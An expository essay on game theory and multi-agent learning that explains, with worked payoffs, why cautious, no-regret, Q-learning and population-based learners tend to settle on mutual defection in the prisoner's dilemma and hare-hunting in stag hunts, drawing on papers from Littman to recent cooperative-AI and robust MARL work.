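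Because the range of equilibrium payoffs is so wide, infra-Bayesian learners reach one almost automatically, and Kosoy has written that they do so "in a rather disappointing manner". Each of two such learners gets at least its maximin payoff, which in a two-player game is also its minimax payoff. Any feasible payoffs above that level belong to some equilibrium, so the learners' payoffs will match an equilibrium whether or not they cooperate. Kosoy observes that they need to learn only the rules of the game, not anything resembling a theory of mind.

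Players can also get the payoffs of an equilibrium without playing one. If Alice and Bob each choose by tossing a coin, they average 1.5 each, the same as in the mixed equilibrium, but tossing coins is not an equilibrium.

With three players, a player's maximin and minimax payoffs may differ. In the three-player game from the UBC problem sheet, the third player can guarantee herself only −1, while her minimax payoff is −0.5. Every equilibrium gives her at least −0.5, so a learner who gets only her guaranteed −1 would do worse than in any equilibrium.

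The folk theorem also requires a game with no known end. Kosoy points out that if players give equal weight to a fixed number of rounds and ignore everything afterwards, the only equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round. Players will defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

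This result depends on the players caring about very small gains. Two players who use tit-for-tat get 2 in every round, and either can gain at most 1 in total, by defecting in the last round. In a game of 1,000 rounds, that raises the player's average by 0.001. Tit-for-tat is therefore very nearly an equilibrium of a long game, even though its outcome differs completely from the exact equilibrium's.

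### From a guarantee to an outcome

Two learners who are each guaranteed at least 1 in the dilemma might both be getting 2. Predicting that they will end up at their maximin payoffs also requires assuming that both fall back on ⊤ and stop testing better hypotheses. A learner falls back on ⊤ if its prior contains no better hypothesis or if the opponent's moves have refuted all the better ones. If it only changes its hypothesis after a refutation, it will then keep ⊤ forever, because no observation can refute ⊤.

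How much such a learner earns depends on the game. In the stag hunt and the pub game, the maximin strategy earns the same on average whatever the other player does, so a learner that acts on ⊤ gets exactly what it could guarantee. In the dilemma it may get much more. For example, a permanent defector averages 2.98 if Bob cooperates at random in 99% of rounds.

In the dilemma, both players can end up defecting even if only one falls back. If Alice defects forever, Bob does best to defect too, and he will if he learns to respond to her. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* considers two learners, one of which runs out of ambitious hypotheses sooner because it has far fewer of them. Mutual defection is described there as the most likely result, because ⊤ is a simple hypothesis and nothing can refute it, but this is an informal expectation, not a theorem. The outcome can be better in the pub game. If Alice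 can't randomize, she plays safe by always going to the Anchor, and Bob does best to join her there. She then gets 3 and he gets 2, although she was only trying to secure 1.

The guarantee allows a learner to keep testing. Suppose Alice has been defecting and now cooperates for 20 rounds to see whether Bob responds. If he keeps defecting, she loses 1 per round, which lowers her average by about 0.02 at γ = 0.999. A patient learner could run such tests as long as they were rare enough. A test might set off a permanent punishment, but that wouldn't make things worse for a player who already faces permanent defection.

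Players in Norman's model of learning can escape from mutual defection. Each player has a hypothesis about the other's strategy, periodically checks it against recent play, and replaces it if the two don't match. The players also make occasional mistakes. Suppose both cooperate only as long as the other has never defected, and one mistake has led them both to keep defecting. If Alice is patient and comes to see even a small probability that Bob will return to cooperation on a certain date, she will find it worth trying to cooperate from that date. If Bob happens to try the same thing, cooperation can begin.

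Norman proves that two patient players of this kind spend most of their time close to efficient equilibria in which they forgive mistakes, provided they rarely make large changes to their hypotheses. His players maximize their expected payoff, not their worst-case payoff, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to robust learners. But it shows that mutual defection need not be permanent when players continue to revise their hypotheses.

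### Minimax-Q

Minimax-Q is the simplest example of a learner that stays with ⊤, because ⊤ is its only hypothesis. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) adapted it from an earlier algorithm, Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates, for each action in each situation, the total discounted payoff that will follow. After each move, it adjusts the estimate for the action it took towards the payoff it just received plus γ times the value of the new situation. That value is the highest estimate among the actions available there.

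Minimax-Q keeps a separate estimate for each combination of its own action a and the opponent's action o. In a repeated game the situation never changes, so after receiving a payoff r the program applies the rule

Q(a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(a, o) + α (r + γV).

Here α is a learning rate that shrinks over time. The value V is no longer the highest estimate in the table. It is now

V = maxₚ minₒ Σₐ p(a) Q(a, o),

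where p(a) is the probability of action a under a mixed strategy p. The program plays the strategy that achieves this maximum, apart from some random moves that help it fill in the table.

If every combination of actions keeps occurring, V approaches the maximin payoff divided by 1 − γ, which is the total discounted value of receiving that payoff in every round forever. In the dilemma with γ = 0.9, V approaches 10, and each estimate approaches the one-round payoff plus 9.

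| Minimax-Q's estimates in the dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 11 | 9 |
| Defect | 12 | 10 |

Defecting has the higher estimate in both columns, so the program defects. The estimate of 11 for mutual cooperation is the value of one round of cooperation followed by permanent defection. Lasting cooperation would be worth 20, but V is always calculated using the least favourable reply in later rounds.

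The opponent's behaviour affects which estimates the program updates and how soon, but not the numbers they approach. The program ends up with the same table whether it faces tit-for-tat or an opponent who defects at random nine times out of ten. If the program also remembered the previous round, it would have a separate table for each possible previous round, but all of them would approach the same four numbers.

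The result can be different if some combinations never occur. For example, if Bob never defects, the two estimates in the right-hand column keep their starting values. Littman started all estimates at 1, so the worst case would look equally bad for both actions, and the program would have no basis for choosing between them.

Two fully trained copies of minimax-Q get 1 each in the dilemma and 1.5 each on average in the pub game. They may well cooperate sometimes during training. In Littman's experiments, the programs chose actions at random a fifth of the time. Two copies that did this in the dilemma would both cooperate in about 1% of rounds. They would learn that mutual cooperation gives them 2 each, but would still go back to defecting.

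Littman designed the algorithm for zero-sum games, where its caution is an advantage. He tested it on a simple version of soccer played on a four-by-five grid. After training each program for a million steps, he stopped its learning and trained a new opponent to beat it. Two programs trained with ordinary Q-learning never scored against these challengers. The minimax-Q program trained against random play won 35% of its games, and the one trained against a copy of itself won 37.5%. A perfect maximin player would have broken even in this game, so a million steps were not enough to reach the guaranteed result. Littman also warned that if a program keeps adapting, an opponent could trick it into learning a poor policy and then exploit it.

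In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he could not at first prove that minimax-Q converges, but he and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that it does in zero-sum games. Because minimax-Q never uses the opponent's payoffs, its estimates in games where both players can gain approach the same values as if those games were zero-sum. But two copies playing such a game may not end up in an equilibrium, as the pub game shows. Shoham and colleagues concluded that minimax-Q is "no longer well motivated" outside zero-sum games. Littman acknowledged in his original paper that considering only zero-sum games left out cooperation, and in the retrospective he doubts that the more general problem can be meaningfully solved.

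### Friend or foe

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, made the assumption about the other player explicit. As Shoham and colleagues describe it, the method is really two algorithms for two different classes of games. Foe-Q calculates V as minimax-Q does. Friend-Q instead uses the highest estimate in the whole table,

V = maxₐ,ₒ Q(a, o),

which amounts to assuming that the other player will do whatever suits the learner best. Friend-Q is meant for games that have one outcome at least as good for every player as any other. The stag hunt is such a game, but the dilemma and the pub game are not.

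The table gives the average payoffs in each game once the learners have filled in their tables and stopped making random moves.

| Game | Two Foe learners | Two Friend learners | A Friend with a Foe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Stag hunt | 3 each | 4 each | Friend 0, Foe 3 |
| Pub game | 1.5 each | 1 each | Friend 2, Foe 1.5 |

In the stag hunt, a Friend learner with a cautious partner hunts stag alone in every round and gets nothing. It never corrects this, because it records the failures under "I hunt stag, my partner hunts hare" and still bases its choice on the estimate for hunting stag together. In the dilemma, a Friend learner does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so two Friend learners both defect. In the pub game, each goes to their own favourite pub and expects the other to be there. They get 1 each, which is less than either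 could have guaranteed by tossing a coin.

Friend-Q and Foe-Q both ignore how often the other player makes each move. Shoham and colleagues describe a learner that instead estimates these frequencies from past play and chooses the action with the best average payoff against them. In the stag hunt, such a learner would soon notice that its partner always hunts hare, and would do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would still defect, because defection is the better reply to any frequencies.

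## Why ordinary learners also end in mutual defection

Two learners can end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma even if neither guards against the worst case. Many standard algorithms score an action by what it would have earned against the moves the other player actually made. Defecting always scores higher this way, because the calculation ignores how the other player would have responded.

### External regret

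External regret is how much more the best fixed action would have earned against the other player's actual moves. If Alice plays aₜ in round t and Bob plays bₜ, her external regret after T rounds is

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

A learner has no external regret if R(T)/T falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other player does. This guarantee also covers every opponent, but it limits the learner's regret and does not directly limit how low its payoff can fall.

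In the dilemma, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating in each round, whatever Bob does. "Always defect" is therefore the best fixed action against any sequence of moves. Alice's external regret is the amount by which always defecting would have beaten her actual play, so it equals the number of rounds in which she cooperated. If her average regret goes to zero, so does the share of rounds in which she cooperates. When two such learners play each other, both end up defecting in almost every round, and their average payoffs approach 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

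This proof does not depend on Bob's strategy, so it also applies when he plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating then gains Alice more in the next round than it loses her in the current one. Apart from small effects at the start and end of the game, her average payoff is 1 plus the share of rounds in which she cooperates. That share equals her average regret, so her payoff rises with her regret. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about two tit-for-tat players, who cooperate forever while their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

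Multiplicative weights, a common algorithm with no external regret, gives each action a weight and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round it multiplies each weight by e^(ηr), where r is what that action would have earned and η is a small learning rate. In the dilemma, the weight of defection grows relative to that of cooperation by a factor of e^η per round, whatever Bob does. If the weights start equal and η is 0.1, the probability of cooperating drops below 1% within 50 rounds. Over an endless game, Alice would cooperate about seven times on average.

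The pub game shows that this mechanism is different from caution. Two cautious players who toss coins each have an external regret of 0.5 per round, because either would have done better by always going to their own favourite pub. Learners with no external regret would not keep tossing coins. In the stag hunt, two learners who always hunt stag have no external regret, whereas maximin players always hunt hare. Of the three games, only the dilemma forces both kinds of learner into the same outcome.

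### Letting the other player react

The fault in external regret is that it holds Bob's moves fixed. If Alice had defected against tit-for-tat from the start, Bob would not have gone on cooperating, so she could never have collected 3 per round. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, argue that external regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts. They study an alternative from 2012 called policy regret, which compares the learner's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it:

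P(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ).

Here bₜ(a) is the move Bob would have made in round t if Alice had played a in every round so far. Against tit-for-tat, the two measures give opposite results.

| Alice's play in 100 rounds against tit-for-tat | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defects | 102 | 0 | 98 |

In a long game against tit-for-tat, no strategy can keep both external and policy regret low, because low external regret requires almost constant defection and low policy regret requires almost constant cooperation. Arora and colleagues prove that such conflicts exist using a different example. If a player's previous two actions were the same, the player earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching, but if they differed, the player earns nothing. Never switching earns the most in the long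 run, yet it has high external regret because switching in any given round would have earned more.

A learner can achieve low policy regret against an opponent whose moves depend only on the last m rounds by dividing the game into blocks longer than m rounds and playing one action throughout each block. Against tit-for-tat, with blocks of 20 rounds, cooperating for a block earns an average payoff of at least 1.9 per round, while defecting earns at most 1.1. An algorithm with no external regret that treats each block as a single round will therefore learn to cooperate.

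Against some opponents with unlimited memory, every algorithm, including this one, has policy regret that grows in proportion to the length of the game. The method also doesn't get two block learners to cooperate with each other. If both use 20-round blocks that start at the same time, neither reacts to the other within a block. Each block is then one round of the dilemma with all payoffs multiplied by 20, so the proof above applies and both learners defect.

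Arora and colleagues have a more general result about learners that face each other. They call an algorithm stable if changing the opponent's last few moves would, on average, barely change what it does next. Multiplicative weights is stable. If both players use stable algorithms with no external regret, neither has policy regret, at least when the comparison changes only the last m moves before each round. This is because Bob's algorithm hardly responds to Alice's recent moves, so letting him react makes almost no difference to the comparison.

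Two multiplicative-weights learners can therefore pass both tests while defecting. Each is right to defect, since Bob's algorithm will defect whatever Alice does, so she can only lose by cooperating, and the same is true for Bob. Players can also cooperate without policy regret, as two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate do. But the standard doesn't require cooperation, and two learners that meet it may still get 1 each.

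Liu and colleagues propose a more demanding measure called repeated policy regret. It compares a learner not only with fixed actions, as the 2018 measure does, but also with strategies that respond to the history of play and can change over time. They prove that no learner can keep this regret low in general unless the comparison strategies change slowly and both those strategies and the opponents have imperfect memories. The memory condition excludes a player who punishes one defection forever.

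For one of their efficient algorithms, the memory condition is too strict to allow the reciprocity necessary for cooperation in the dilemma. With two players, the probability of any action after one history must be at least 7/8 of its probability after any other. By cooperating, Alice could then raise Bob's chance of cooperating in the next round by at most about 7 percentage points. That increase would add about 0.13 to her expected payoff, with even smaller effects in later rounds, while cooperating lowers her current payoff by 1. Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions but requires opponents who change their strategies slowly.

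Liu and colleagues also prove that if all players keep this kind of regret low, their play approximates an equilibrium of the repeated game, but permanent defection is one of those equilibria. Their experiments produced more cooperation in the stag hunt, but Liu and colleagues leave open whether one can prove that low regret leads players to the better equilibrium in particular kinds of games.

### Choosing an algorithm in advance

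Since Bob's best reply depends on Alice's algorithm, she might do better by choosing her algorithm with his response in mind. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies a learner that knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's when it commits to an algorithm. The opponent knows the algorithm and both players' payoffs, and plays the sequence of moves that maximizes its own total payoff.

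One algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much in the long run whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and strictly more for some payoffs. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it. This differs from the Pareto efficiency of an outcome because it compares one player's earnings across many possible opponents, so a Pareto-optimal algorithm can still lead to an outcome that is bad for both players.

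Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that multiplicative weights is dominated in some games, including one where the learner has three actions and the opponent has two. The algorithm responds to the average of all past play, and an opponent can exploit this by playing one way for half the game and then switching. In some auctions, a seller can use the same weakness to extract the full value of the goods from a bidder.

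A stronger standard called swap regret protects against this kind of manipulation. For each action separately, it measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing every use of that action with another. Every algorithm with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal, and in almost all games these algorithms give an opponent the same set of long-run outcomes to choose from.

In the dilemma, a player who always defects has no swap regret, so permanent defection is Pareto-optimal, even though tit-for-tat does better against an opponent with ordinary dilemma payoffs. Such an opponent does best to cooperate with tit-for-tat, which gives the learner 2 per round instead of 1. But the learner might face an opponent who prefers to cooperate whatever the learner does. Against this opponent, permanent defection would earn 3 per round and tit-for-tat only 2. Neither algorithm dominates the other,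 and a learner who doesn't know the opponent's payoffs can't tell which is better.

Some games have infinitely many Pareto-optimal algorithms with no external regret, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show how to build them. Their method starts with an algorithm that has no swap regret and adds other long-run outcomes that the two players could agree on. Each added outcome must give the learner more than its maximin payoff and leave it with no external regret. Mutual cooperation in the dilemma fails the second condition because it leaves the learner with a regret of 1 per round, so a learner can't offer cooperation there without giving up the no-regret guarantee.

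### The Traveler's Dilemma

Even players whose interests are nearly the same can undercut each other until they reach the worst outcome. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) illustrates this with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The service's overall quality, q, is the lower of the two levels. Each agent earns q, and the one that chose the lower level also earns a bonus of 4. If the levels are equal, each agent earns a bonus of 2.

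If both choose 7, they earn 9 each, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10 and leaves the other with 6. At every level k above 0, matching the other agent earns k + 2, while going one level lower earns k + 3. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose 0, where they earn 2 each and provide a worthless service. This is also the minimax outcome, since choosing 0 guarantees 2 and any higher level risks earning nothing. A cautious agent chooses 0 immediately, and agents that keep choosing the best reply to each other's last choice reach it one step at a time.

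Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff, such as no-regret learning, Q-learning with random exploration, and gradient ascent, would converge to mutual defection. They give no proof or experiment for this claim.

There is a short proof for learners with no swap regret. Level 7 is never the best reply to any forecast of the other agent's choice, so both learners must almost entirely stop choosing it. Once they do, level 6 is never the best reply either, and the same reasoning eliminates every level down to 1.

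In the Traveler's Dilemma, low external regret alone isn't enough to make both agents descend to level 0. Suppose they move through the levels from 7 to 0 together and then start again. They average 5.5 each, while no fixed level would have earned more than 4.5 against the other's moves. Neither agent has any external regret, but both are choosing levels that a learner with no swap regret would abandon. Low external regret is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better in every round.

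### Early experiments with universal learners

A learner that plans ahead can avoid the faulty comparison in external regret but may still fail to cooperate with another learner. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) tested two simplified versions of "universal" algorithms, which could in principle learn almost any task. In their dilemma, each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator got 0.

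The first learner was Bayesian. It assumed that the opponent's next move depended only on both players' moves in the last round, with fixed but unknown probabilities. It planned up to eight rounds ahead, so it could account for how its present move would affect later ones. The second learner chose among 16 simple strategies, or experts, each specifying a move for every possible result of the previous round. It followed the chosen expert for a block of rounds before evaluating it, and the blocks grew longer over time. A shorter trial could miss the benefit of cooperating with tit-for-tat, which comes one round later.

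Both learners could cooperate with opponents that rewarded it. The Bayesian learner soon cooperated with tit-for-tat and with a stricter version that required two cooperative moves in a row. It failed against a version that required three, because earning the reward took a sequence of moves that its beliefs made unlikely, and it would have had to search much deeper to find that sequence worthwhile. The expert-based learner succeeded against the three-move version too, though it learned far more slowly. Poland and Hutter let it play 20,000 rounds, compared with 100 for most tests of the Bayesian learner.

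The learners mostly defected against each other. Expert-based learners usually failed to escape mutual defection, whether paired with each other or with a Bayesian learner. These pairs did sometimes learn to cooperate after particular results of the previous round. Two identical Bayesian learners made the same move in every round and so failed to learn properly. When Poland and Hutter gave one of them a different planning depth, neither learned to cooperate.

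A plausible explanation is that each learner was outside the class of opponents the other could handle well. The Bayesian learner's hypotheses all described opponents with fixed habits, but the other learner's habits kept changing, so none of the hypotheses was correct (the Bayesian learner had no "grain of truth"). The experiments are too limited to establish this explanation, because they used small classes of models and experts and at most ten runs of each pairing. The structure of the game also mattered, since the mixed pair learned to cooperate in almost half of the stag hunt runs.

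### Partners who never meet again

So far, the same two players have met in every round, and a better learner might have discovered that its partner would reciprocate. A mortal population game removes that possibility. It has two very large populations, and in each round every member of one plays the dilemma once with a randomly chosen member of the other. Players remember their own past games but know nothing about a new partner's history. After each round, each player survives with probability γ, which again acts as the discount factor. A newborn with no memories replaces each player who dies.

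A fixed point of this process is a distribution of memories in each population that stays the same from one round to the next, even though individual players keep learning, dying and being replaced. At a fixed point, a share (1 − γ)γᵗ of each population has played exactly t games. If each player's move probabilities depend only on its own history, at least one fixed point exists by the Schauder fixed-point theorem.

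At a fixed point, each player faces moves drawn independently, with the same probabilities in every round. Nothing the player does noticeably affects its later partners, so the assumption behind external regret, which was false against tit-for-tat, is now true. A learner can do well by counting past moves and choosing the best reply to their frequencies.

As γ approaches 1, most players live long enough to learn this best reply. If all of them use learning rules that succeed in such a steady environment, the average behaviour of the populations approaches a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the dilemma is mutual defection. The conditional strategies behind the folk theorem need either reputation or the threat of retaliation. Here a player can't build a reputation because its next partner knows nothing about it, and it can't threaten to retaliate because it will almost certainly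 never meet the same partner again.

With multiplicative weights in the dilemma, the populations reach the fixed point from every starting point, because each player's chance of cooperating depends only on its age. The existence of a fixed point doesn't guarantee this in general. At a learning rate of 0.1, about 6% of all moves are cooperative when γ is 0.99, and young players make nearly all of them. When γ is 0.999, only about 0.7% of moves are cooperative.

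## Why cautious players miss the better outcome in stag hunts

In the stag hunt, trust is enough to make cooperation the better choice. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, so only doubt about the partner keeps a player from doing it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better choice even for a player who trusts their partner to cooperate.

### How much trust the hunt requires

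Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will hunt stag with probability p. She expects 4p from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice if p is more than 3/4. The threshold is high because she loses 3 by hunting stag when Bob hunts hare, but only 1 by hunting hare when Bob hunts stag.

Now suppose Alice believes only that p lies between 0.6 and 0.95. She would hunt stag if she went by the middle of this range, 0.775, but if she judges by the lowest value, she expects only 2.4 from stag and hunts hare. By this rule, she will hunt stag only if her lowest probability reaches 3/4.

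Experience should narrow the range. Under one simple rule, Alice adds two imaginary rounds to her record and allows that Bob might have hunted either animal in them. If he has hunted stag in k of n real rounds, her range runs from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). If he hunted stag in all of the first six rounds, the bottom of her range would be 6/8, which is high enough for her to join him.

But if Bob follows the same rule, she will never see those six rounds. Before the first round, each player's range runs from 0 to 1, so both hunt hare. After it, each range runs from 0 to 2/3, and even a player who judged by the highest value would hunt hare, so caution decides only the first round. From then on, both have good evidence that the other hunts hare, and neither learns that the other was willing to switch.

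These players would respond to evidence of cooperation, but neither produces any, whereas a learner that acts on the vacuous hypothesis would hunt hare whatever it observed. Alice could produce this evidence by hunting stag alone for the first six rounds, after which Bob would join her. She would give up 3 in each of those rounds and gain 1 in every later one, which is worthwhile if γ is at least about 0.95. If they had already hunted hare together for ten rounds, she would have to hunt stag alone for 36 rounds to persuade him, and γ would have to be at least about 0.992. A learner that treats Bob's behaviour as fixed would have no reason to try this.

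### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists compare the two equilibria of a stag hunt in two ways. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that gives every player more. Here that is hunting stag together, which pays each player 4 instead of 3. Hunting hare together is the risk-dominant equilibrium, because hare is the better bet against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either animal. In a symmetric game like this one, hunting hare together is risk-dominant when the threshold for stag is above 1/2.

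A risk-dominant action can still be unsafe. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 1/4, and hunting stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. A maximin player would still hunt hare, because a stag hunter may get nothing.

Risk dominance can predict where a group ends up even when none of its members guards against the worst case. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite group in which the more successful action spreads while players keep making occasional random changes, called mutations.

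In a small example of their mechanism, twelve hunters each hunt once with every other hunter in each round. In the next round, each hunter chooses the animal that earned more on average, with a 1% chance of picking the other by mistake. If everyone starts with stag and two hunters choose hare by mistake, the other ten still average 3.27, more than a hare is worth, so the group returns to stag. If three make that mistake, the other nine average only 2.91 and everyone turns to hare. Once everyone is hunting hare, nine hunters who chose stag by mistake would also average 2.91, so returning to stag takes ten simultaneous mistakes.

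Three or more mistakes coincide about once in 4,900 rounds, and ten or more about once in 10¹⁸ rounds. The group therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare, wherever it began. If mistakes become ten times rarer, both shifts slow down, but the return to stag slows about ten million times more than the shift to hare.

An outcome is stochastically stable if a group continues to show it with positive frequency as mistakes become vanishingly rare. *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* attributes this concept to Dean Foster and Peyton Young and reports that the risk-dominant strategy is the stable one in the 1993 model. Young reached the same conclusion that year for players who remember only a sample of recent play and usually choose the best reply to it. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), his result covers two-by-two games with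 two equilibria, where a player would do strictly worse by deviating alone from either one.

### What the prediction depends on

The waiting times can be so long that the prediction has little practical meaning. In a group of 100 hunters, 25 would have to make a mistake in the same round to end the stag hunt. With a 1% error rate, that would take more than 10²⁶ rounds on average, so a group that started by hunting stag would in effect continue to do so. *Coalitional stochastic stability* notes that the wait can be much shorter if a group can move between equilibria in a series of small steps.

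The same work reports an objection by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who proved that any outcome that is stable without errors can be selected if the error rates are chosen suitably. For example, hunters might experiment more when they are doing badly. If the twelve hunters tried the other animal 10% of the time when everyone hunted hare, but only 0.02% of the time when everyone hunted stag, they would spend most of their time hunting stag. *Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games* (Jindani, 2024) cites experiments in which people did deviate more when their payoffs were low. Still, the rates in this example have to differ by a factor of 500.

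The result also depends on how the hunters meet. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, assumed that players pair off at random and compare the average payoffs that each action actually earned. With this change, only the payoff-dominant equilibrium survives as mistakes become rare.

Suppose the twelve hunters form six random pairs each round instead of all hunting with one another. If everyone is hunting hare and two hunters choose stag by mistake, they may happen to be partners. Both then earn 4, stag has the higher average payoff, and everyone copies them. To end a stag hunt, at least three hunters must choose hare by mistake, each leaving a different partner with nothing. With a 1% error rate, the group shifts to stag about once in 1,800 rounds and to hare about once in 6,700, so it hunts stag nearly four fifths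 of the time. With a 0.1% error rate, it hunts stag 97% of the time.

Two lucky mistakes are enough to switch a group of any size to stag, which explains why Robson and Vega-Redondo found relatively fast convergence. With a 1% error rate, a group of 100 would switch to stag after about 500 rounds, while switching back would take at least 21 simultaneous mistakes. Another learning rule, from Pradelski and Young (2011), selects an equilibrium with the highest total payoff in almost all games that have an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, even though each player reacts only to its own payoffs.

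None of these models includes players who judge by the worst case. In the 1993 model, such players would probably make hare even more stable. If each of 100 hunters subtracted 0.1 from the observed share of stag hunters before deciding, about 15 mistakes would end the stag hunt instead of 25. Cautious players also wouldn't reach the stag outcome in the way Robson and Vega-Redondo found, which requires hunters to copy an action because it just did well, without considering how likely they are to find a partner for it. A hunter who considered those chances would notice that only two of the twelve hunted stag.

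### Larger groups

Trust is harder to justify in groups that depend on their least cooperative member. In 1990, the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment on such a game, in which each participant chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A participant who chose e in a group whose lowest choice was m earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20m − 0.10e.

Participants each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a participant who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium, because going one level higher alone costs a participant 10 cents, while going one level lower saves 10 cents but loses 20. The maximin choice is 1.

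Groups of 14 to 16 people soon had at least one member at level 1, and by the tenth round most members had chosen it. Most pairs who kept the same partner ended at level 7. The payoff rule was the same for both, but players in the larger groups needed more confidence in each of the others. Raising one's effort by a level costs 10 cents for certain and earns 20 cents only if everyone else chooses at least that level, so a player at least breaks even on average if the probability of that is 1/2 or more. In a pair, the partner must be at least 50% likely to choose the higher level. In a group of 15, if the others choose independently, each of them must be about 95% likely to do so.

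Members of fixed pairs also had more influence, since one could stay at 7 and give the other a reason to follow. In a large group, one person's high effort changes nothing if anyone else stays low.

### A simulated hunt with cautious learners

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how a learner's degree of caution affects its play. The agents choose actions at random, with better actions more likely, and they value an action less if its payoff depends heavily on what the partner does.

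In one test, two agents moved around a nine-by-nine grid, picked up stags or hares and then met to collect their payoffs. An agent that chose hare always received 2, while an agent that chose stag received 4 if the other did the same and nothing otherwise. Stag is the better choice only when the other agent's probability of choosing it is above 1/2, so neither choice is risk-dominant in the payoff table alone. But the hares lay next to the starting points and the stags in the corners, so hunting stag took more walking.

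After training, pairs of less cautious players hunted stag and earned a combined 60 or so per episode, while pairs of more cautious players hunted hare and earned about 20, a third as much.

The setting that controls caution, τ, is easy to misread. Gonzales and colleagues define the value of an uncertain payoff X as

−(1/τ) log E[e^(−τX)],

where E stands for the average. When τ is close to 0, this is nearly the ordinary average, and as τ grows, it approaches the worst possible payoff. A larger τ should therefore mean more caution. Under this formula, an agent with τ = 1 would hunt stag only if its partner did so with a probability of at least 0.88.

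In the experiment, however, pairs with τ of 0.5 or more hunted stag, and pairs with τ of 0.05 or less hunted hare. Gonzales and colleagues describe the agents with low τ as more risk-averse, but under their own formula, low τ means near-indifference to risk. Their description seems to fit the experiment better than the formula does, because an otherwise similar algorithm with no risk aversion learned to hunt stag, as the agents with high τ did. If low τ had meant near-indifference to risk, the agents with low τ should have hunted stag too.

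The researchers then made one partner unreliable by sometimes replacing its chosen move with a fixed one, such as always walking in the same direction. The cautious, hare-hunting pairs kept most of their earnings at every level of disruption, while the stag-hunting pairs' earnings dropped sharply. But this comparison measures each pair against its own undisturbed earnings. A stag-hunting pair that kept only 40% of 60 would still earn 24, more than a hare-hunting pair that kept all of 20.

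Caution looked better in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. When their partner made fixed moves 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their reward, while less cautious agents and the two comparison algorithms kept less than 40%. Caution also reduced reward only slightly when both agents behaved normally. Unlike the stag hunt, Overcooked has no safe task that an agent can do alone for a reasonable reward, so a cautious agent still has to cooperate. Gonzales and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed, so another training run might give different figures.

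### Training against hostile partners

Developers can also make a learner cautious indirectly, by training it against a partner that looks for its weaknesses. In a zero-sum game, an opponent that tries to lower the learner's score is playing well. In a cooperative game, such a partner lowers its own score too, and its easiest method is to stop cooperating. The learner can't prevent this, so it has nothing to learn from it.

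Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In one version of Overcooked, two earlier training methods meant to produce agents with different cooking styles instead produced agents that stood in front of the plate dispenser when they met a partner from outside their own team. One method's agents scored 240 with their own partners and about 1 with others.

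The proposed solution requires the hostile partner's policy to be the best response to at least one policy the learner could have. To enforce this, the method adds a second agent, called a manipulator. The partner is trained only to maximise its own payoff with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game, not to lower the learner's payoff. The manipulator is trained to behave so that the policy the partner learns there gives the learner a low payoff.

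Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in a game where two agents are rewarded for collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. A learner trained with an ordinary hostile partner earned nothing, because the partner learned to collect no coins. A learner trained with the new method, which rules out such sabotage, earned 0.65 during training, and 0.72 and 0.88 against two kinds of attack that also ruled it out. A learner trained only with copies of itself earned 0.98 during training, but one of these attacks cut its reward to 0.16. In the kitchen, the method found a more useful weakness in one agent, which had learned to expect that both would walk around each other clockwise. A partner that went counterclockwise reduced its reward from 240 to 4.6.

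Requiring partners to be rational rules out those who harm themselves for no reason, but it would not get a learner to hunt stag. A partner who expects the learner to hunt hare does best by hunting hare too, so that choice counts as rational. It is also the choice that hurts a stag hunter most, so a learner that prepares for the worst rational partner will still hunt hare.

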